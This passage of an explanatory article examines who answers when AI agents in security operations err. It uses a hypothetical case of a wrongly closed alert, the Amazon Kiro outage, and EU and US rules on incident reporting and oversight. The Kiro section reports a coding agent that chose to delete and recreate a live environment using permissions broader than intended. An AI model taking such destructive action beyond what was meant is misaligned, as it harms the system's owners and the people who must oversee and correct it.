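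Berroubache says in the InfoQ article that he would now add a separate agent to Orange's system to check whether each action had the intended effect. The DigiCert case suggests that ordinary code could do much of this checking, for example by testing whether a computer can still make secure connections after Defender quarantines a file.

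## Who answers for a wrong decision

Suppose the theft behind the accountant's 02:10 login succeeds because several parties make mistakes. The employer bought its chain of agents from a pipeline vendor, which uses a language model hosted by another company. A managed security firm, which watches other organizations' systems for a fee, supplies the night analysts. In March, an update to the vendor's filter causes it to drop device records as noise, including one showing an unfamiliar phone. The investigating agent searches for a new device, finds nothing and marks the alert benign. An analyst with forty other alerts waiting approves the closure after twenty seconds, and two weeks later the 900 files are for sale.

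### What each party controlled

| Party | What it controlled | What it could have known |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | which logs to keep, whether to install the update, what the contracts require | that device records had stopped arriving |
| Pipeline vendor | the filter's default rules and the agent's instructions | that the update drops device records, but perhaps not that this customer needed them |
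| Model provider | how the model behaves and when a new version replaces it | how the model tends to treat empty searches, but nothing about this alert |
| Managed security firm | the analysts' workload and the procedure for closing alerts | that its analysts were closing alerts within seconds |
| Analyst | whether to approve, escalate or look further | that the search had found nothing, but not that a filter had removed the record |

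The analyst is the easiest person to identify because the case record includes their name and the time they clicked. The filter update that removed the most important evidence may have no name attached.

The vendor, the agent and the analyst all made mistakes that contributed to the error, so asking who caused it doesn't narrow the list much. If the filter had kept the record, the agent would probably have found the phone. If the agent had treated its empty search as inconclusive, or the analyst had escalated the alert, someone might have locked the account in time.

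Who caused the error and who had a duty to prevent it are separate questions. Suppose the vendor had promised to announce filter changes and the employer had agreed to test them. If the vendor announced this change and the employer installed it without testing it, the vendor's rule still helped cause the error, but only the employer failed in its duty.

Liability means having to pay compensation or face a penalty, and it depends on law and contracts. The employer may be liable to the customers named in the 900 files even though none of its staff handled the alert. It could then try to recover the money from the vendor, but software contracts commonly cap what a vendor owes. If the cap is one year's fees of $120,000 and the loss is $2 million, the employer must cover at least $1.88 million unless another party or an insurer pays. The analyst could lose their job but is unlikely to face a claim,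 because in many countries employers are liable for mistakes their staff make at work.

New EU product-liability rules, which cover products sold from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and don't require proof of negligence. They would be of little help to the employer, because they compensate individuals, not companies.

### The dispute over Amazon's Kiro

Amazon and the *Financial Times* have argued publicly about a case of this kind involving Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. Kiro is not a security-operations system, but the case is useful here because companies rarely argue in public about who is responsible for an agent's actions.

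The newspaper reported in February 2026 that Kiro had caused an outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, in December 2025. The table combines the newspaper's account, as summarized in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, with Amazon's replies.

| | The newspaper's sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Engineers let Kiro make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment" | User error, specifically misconfigured access controls |
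| Extent | 13 hours, one customer-facing system | One service, Cost Explorer, in one of 39 regions, with no customer inquiries |
| Permissions | AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the person using them | The engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected" |
| Approval | The engineers didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require | Kiro asks for authorization by default |

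The two accounts largely agree on the facts. An engineer's role allowed more than it should have, the agent could use that role, and nobody else had to approve the change. Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand, and calls the involvement of AI a coincidence. Amazon is right that a person with that role could also have deleted the environment, but the permissions only made the deletion possible. If the newspaper's sources are right, Kiro chose to delete the environment, and an engineer working by hand might have chosen a smaller repair.

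The term "user error" also doesn't identify which user made the error. It could be the engineer who used the role, the person who set it up, or the managers who allowed changes to a live system without a second approval. Amazon didn't explain in its statements whether the engineer approved the deletion or had switched off Kiro's requests for authorization. The answer would greatly affect how much blame the engineer deserves.

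Afterwards Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. The Decoder finds this hard to reconcile with the claim that the engineer was simply at fault. The change does suggest that Amazon was responsible for providing the missing safeguard. However, companies should be able to improve their safeguards without admitting fault, and US courts generally don't accept such improvements as proof of negligence. The Stack points out that Amazon didn't say who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by agents.

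The newspaper also reported a second incident involving another Amazon tool. A senior AWS employee called the two outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon said it was "entirely false" that a second event had affected AWS, and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

A similar argument followed in March about outages in Amazon's online store. Fortune (2026) describes internal documents, seen by CNBC and the *Financial Times*, that first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents. According to CNBC, someone deleted the reference before the meeting about the incidents. Amazon replied that only one of them involved an AI tool. In that case, an engineer had followed wrong advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon again blamed user error, and its own systems for letting the error spread so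 far.

The accountant's alert is more like the wiki case than the Kiro outage. In both the alert and the wiki case, software gave a person a wrong answer based on faulty information, and the person acted on it. If a company records every such case as user error, it may never find out how often its tools give bad advice. A company that sells the tools, as Amazon does, also has a reason to delete the mention of AI.

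### Duties an organization can't hand over

EU law leaves much of the duty with the organization that runs the systems, even when it outsources the security work. The NIS2 directive of 2022 covers mostly medium-sized and large organizations in sectors such as energy, transport and health. It also covers managed security firms, so in the accountant's case both the firm and its client might have duties. Under Article 20, an organization's management must approve its security measures, oversee them and take training. Member states must also make it possible to hold managers liable for infringements. A board that approved a chain of agents without asking what its filters discard would struggle to show that it had overseen them. The details depend on each country's law.

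DORA, the EU regulation on digital resilience in finance, is stricter. It has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Article 5 gives management ultimate responsibility for technology risk. Article 28 adds that a firm using outside technology services remains fully responsible for meeting its obligations. A bank could recover money from the vendor whose filter dropped the record, but it would still answer to its supervisor for the failure.

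A 2023 US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule requires listed companies to disclose material cybersecurity incidents, meaning those that would matter to a reasonable investor. The rule covers information systems that a company uses as well as those it owns. Companies must also describe in their annual reports how they manage cyber risk and how the board oversees it. If a company told investors that its analysts review every alert, that statement would be false if its AI agents closed some alerts without an analyst's review.

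All these rules have reporting deadlines, as does the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law:

| Rule | First report due | Later reports |
|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | 24 hours after becoming aware of a significant incident | 72 hours after becoming aware, then a final report a month after that notification |
| DORA | 4 hours after classifying an incident as major, normally within 24 hours of becoming aware | 72 hours after the first report, then a final report within a month |
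| GDPR | 72 hours after becoming aware of a breach of personal data, unless a risk to people is unlikely | further details as they emerge |
| SEC rule | four business days after deciding that an incident is material | updates with missing details |

The deadlines depend on what the organization knows, so a wrong dismissal can delay the report. The employer in the example probably became aware of the theft when the files appeared for sale. European data-protection authorities consider an organization aware once it is reasonably certain that a breach has occurred, but they also expect it to have measures to detect breaches promptly. The employer might therefore meet the 72-hour deadline and still have to explain why it took two weeks to notice the theft.

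Responsibility is harder to assign when an agent's verdict is correct but nobody reads it in time. Suppose an agent marks an alert malicious at 23:00 on Saturday and the first person sees it at 08:00 on Monday, 33 hours later. If the organization became aware when the agent marked the alert, it has already missed the 24-hour deadline under NIS2. The directive doesn't address whether an agent's verdict counts as awareness. An organization would be unwise to assume that awareness starts only when a person reads the alert, especially if it lets the same agent lock accounts based on its verdicts.

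Individual security leaders have faced legal action too. In 2023 the SEC sued the software company SolarWinds and its head of security, Timothy Brown, mainly accusing them of misleading investors about the company's security rather than of failing to detect an attack. A judge dismissed most of the case in 2024, and the SEC dropped the rest in November 2025.

### The EU AI Act and software used only for cybersecurity

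The EU's AI Act of 2024 reserves most of its duties for "high-risk" systems, which include certain AI systems used as safety components in critical infrastructure, such as the supply of electricity or water. A recital (an explanatory passage in the law) excludes an agent that reads a power company's security logs, because components intended "solely for cybersecurity purposes" should not count as safety components (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*).

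Draft guidance in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* classifies as not high-risk a system that watches an electricity grid's communication networks and alerts security staff to possible intrusions. The system in this example operates independently of the equipment that controls the physical grid. An agent that could disconnect a control computer to contain an intrusion wouldn't fit that description, so its status is less certain.

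The boundary is unclear even for systems that only detect problems. Under the same guidance, software that finds anomalies in a grid's operating data is high-risk if it supports decisions about, for example, shutdowns. Another system that finds anomalies in such data is not high-risk, because a person checks the anomalies and the results might be used later to improve operations. A security agent that reads both network logs and operating data could resemble either example.

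In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and postponed most of the high-risk rules. They now apply from 2 December 2027, instead of August 2026, to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include critical infrastructure and employment. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027.

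Several of the other changes affect who answers for a security agent:

- A safety function is now one that the provider intends, so the vendor's description of its product carries more weight. A customer that changes the purpose and thereby makes the system high-risk can take on the provider's duties itself.
- In that case the original provider has to cooperate with the customer. A supplier of components for a high-risk system also has to agree in writing what information and access it will give. The amendment adds fines for breaking these obligations.
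- The EU's AI Office will generally supervise a system whose provider belongs to the same group of companies as the provider of the underlying model. National authorities remain responsible for most other systems, including one that a vendor builds on another company's model.
- Organizations that use AI must take measures to support their staff's knowledge of it. The earlier wording required them to ensure a sufficient level.

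Systems already in use before the high-risk rules start are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. It isn't obvious whether replacing an agent's model counts. There is a good argument that it sometimes should, because a new model can change how the agent behaves even if its tools and instructions stay the same.

### Personnel records and locked accounts

Personnel records can make an investigation more accurate. If the accountant is on an approved trip to the country the login came from, an agent has a good reason to consider the login harmless. If the accountant has resigned and leaves on Friday, the 900 files look more suspicious. Elastic's pattern agent receives this kind of information, including whether a user is new or about to leave.

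The GDPR accepts network security as a legitimate reason to process personal data, but the organization should use no more data than the task requires. The agent needs information about whether and where the accountant is travelling, not about the accountant's salary, medical leave or disciplinary history. A safer design would give it a tool that answers only that question instead of access to the whole file. However, the tool could omit something important, such as that the trip ended a day early.

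If an agent treats every resignation as a warning sign, innocent employees who have given notice will face more investigations than colleagues who behave the same way. A team should therefore measure how often alerts about leavers are false, and tell staff that it uses information about resignations.

The agents' own logs can contain sensitive material. Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of security, says the activity data that the company's Cowork product can send to a SIEM includes the text of employees' prompts by default. He advises companies to settle privacy and retention concerns before turning on this export. Otherwise, an employee's question about an illness could end up in a database that the whole security team can search.

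A locked account can also raise employment questions. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Locking the accountant out for an hour probably doesn't reach that level, but an unpaid suspension based on the agent's verdict might. Having a manager sign off doesn't necessarily avoid the rule. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score was an automated decision if lenders relied on it heavily. An agent's verdict could be treated similarly if managers routinely follow it.

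Annex III of the AI Act, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, includes AI intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behavior. Draft guidance in the European Commission's *Employment* gives the example of a tutoring platform that automatically suspends tutors with low ratings. The Commission treats such a suspension as ending the working relationship in practice, whatever the platform calls it. It excludes a system that tracks parcels from the category because any monitoring of the couriers is incidental.

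An agent that locks an account because someone stole the password seems closer to the parcel system. One that scores employees on how likely they are to steal data is closer to the tutoring platform, and its maker would struggle to get an exemption. The law firm Faegre Drinker notes that the Act's exemptions for minor tasks don't cover a listed system that profiles people, which includes evaluating their reliability or behavior. An organization that starts with the first kind of agent and later adds a risk score for each employee could therefore take on new legal duties without buying a new product.

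### Giving each agent its own identity

When an agent works under an analyst's account, the logs attribute its actions to the analyst, who may never have seen them. Clinton describes a range of arrangements, from an agent that has its own service account and permission to do a single job, to an employee who uses an agent at the keyboard and is accountable for the result. Accountability is unclear between the two, where an agent uses a person's permissions in systems that the person isn't watching.

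Kiro seems to have worked in this middle range, if AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the operator, as reported. A separate identity with narrower permissions could have prevented the deletion, however broad the engineer's role was. In the accountant's case, separate identities would show that the agent proposed closing the alert and the analyst approved it. Each agent's identity still needs a person or team responsible for it, because a service account can't be held accountable.

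Products don't always keep the records this requires. Clinton says that Cowork can report each tool call with the user's identity, but that as of July 2026 its activity didn't appear in Anthropic's formal audit logs. A customer that wants evidence for a later dispute has to keep its own copy of the reported activity.

Government agencies are also addressing accountability for AI agents. In a February 2026 concept paper, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for advice on how to identify software and AI agents, limit what they may do and connect their actions to the people who authorized them. NIST is also adapting its catalog of security controls to AI, with separate versions for single agents and groups of agents. *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026), from cyber agencies in the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom,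 treats unclear accountability as a separate risk. It advises organizations to start with low-risk tasks.

None of this guidance makes anyone liable by itself. But a court or regulator deciding whether an organization took reasonable care could ask why it ignored the advice.

### What contracts and internal rules can assign

An employer can't contract out of its duties to a regulator, but it can decide in advance who has to do what. Five rules would have helped in the accountant's case:

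| Rule | What it would have changed |
|---|---|
| A named owner for each stage | One person would have had to accept the loss of the device records |
| A separate identity for each agent | The record would distinguish the agent's proposal from the analyst's approval |
| Approval of changes | Someone would have run known attacks through the new filter before installing it |
| Retention of records | Investigators could find out what the filter dropped and what the agent received |
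| Notice of model changes | The team could have checked how a new model handles empty searches |

The owner of a stage shouldn't be the only person who checks it. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the EU's code of practice requires makers of large AI models to assign four separate responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The code wasn't written for SOCs, and a team of six can't put four people on every filter, but it could have one engineer own the filter and another test it.

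Organizations can also easily lose track of who owns an agent when employees build their own. Clinton reports that staff outside engineering built the agents used by Anthropic's risk and compliance teams. He considers this acceptable because they used an internal platform where the security team could see the agents. An organization that allows this needs to record who takes over an agent when its builder changes jobs.

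Organizations should base how long they keep their agents' records on how long attacks stay hidden. In espionage cases, as described earlier, the median time from break-in to detection was 122 days. If an organization kept records for 90 days, those from the day of the break-in would be gone by the time it was detected in at least half of such cases. Keeping records longer means keeping more personal data, so the organization should restrict who can read the older ones.

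A vendor can promise notice of a model change only if the model provider gives it notice. Suppose the provider announces 60 days ahead that it will retire a version, and the vendor spends 30 days testing the replacement. If the vendor tells the employer only after finishing those tests, the employer has 30 days left for its own. The contract should also cover changes made under the same version name, such as a stricter safety filter that makes the model refuse some investigations.

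DORA already requires some of these terms. When an outside service supports an important function, the contract must include audit rights and notice of developments that could seriously affect the service. Smaller companies outside finance have less bargaining power, and a large vendor may refuse to change its standard contract. They can still keep the original logs and, where the product allows it, delay updates until they have tested them.

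### When the named approver has little control

The strongest reason to distrust these arrangements is that an organization can name an approver mainly to have someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). Just as a car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside, an operator with little control over an automated system can take the blame and protect the system's reputation and its makers.

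A system's design can contribute a great deal to an analyst's mistakes. In Microsoft's phishing trial, analysts who saw a wrong "not malicious" verdict missed far more attacks than those who worked without the AI. Any one analyst could have done better, but an employer that introduces such a system can expect its staff as a group to make these extra mistakes.

According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the European Commission's draft guidelines state that human involvement does not affect whether an AI system is high-risk. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* adds that a system used for employment decisions may be high-risk even when a manager remains formally responsible. For high-risk systems, the EU AI Act will require organizations to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Most security agents will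 fall outside this requirement, but it is a sensible standard for them too.

Removing the approver's name wouldn't solve the problem, because if nobody is responsible for a closure, everyone involved can blame someone else and analysts have less reason to read the evidence. Clinton argues that only people with the authority to accept a risk should accept it. An analyst on a night shift usually has no authority over the filter, the model or the number of alerts in the queue, so approving a closure can't reasonably mean accepting the risks that come from them as well.

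It is fairer to hold people responsible for what they could see and change. An approver should have the evidence on screen, enough time to read it, and permission to escalate without a penalty for being slow. If a proper review takes ten minutes, an analyst can complete at most 48 in an eight-hour shift, even without a break. A firm that assigns 200 per shift has decided that most won't get a proper review, and it should answer for that decision.

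In the accountant's case, the employer and the vendor should therefore both answer for the lost device record, in proportions that depend on what the vendor announced and what the employer had agreed to test. The vendor should also answer for an agent that took an empty search as a sign of safety, and the managed security firm for a queue that left the analyst twenty seconds to decide. The analyst's responsibility depends mainly on what the screen showed. The analyst should have questioned the verdict if the screen clearly showed that the search had found nothing, but had almost no basis for a different decision if it showed only "benign" and a button.
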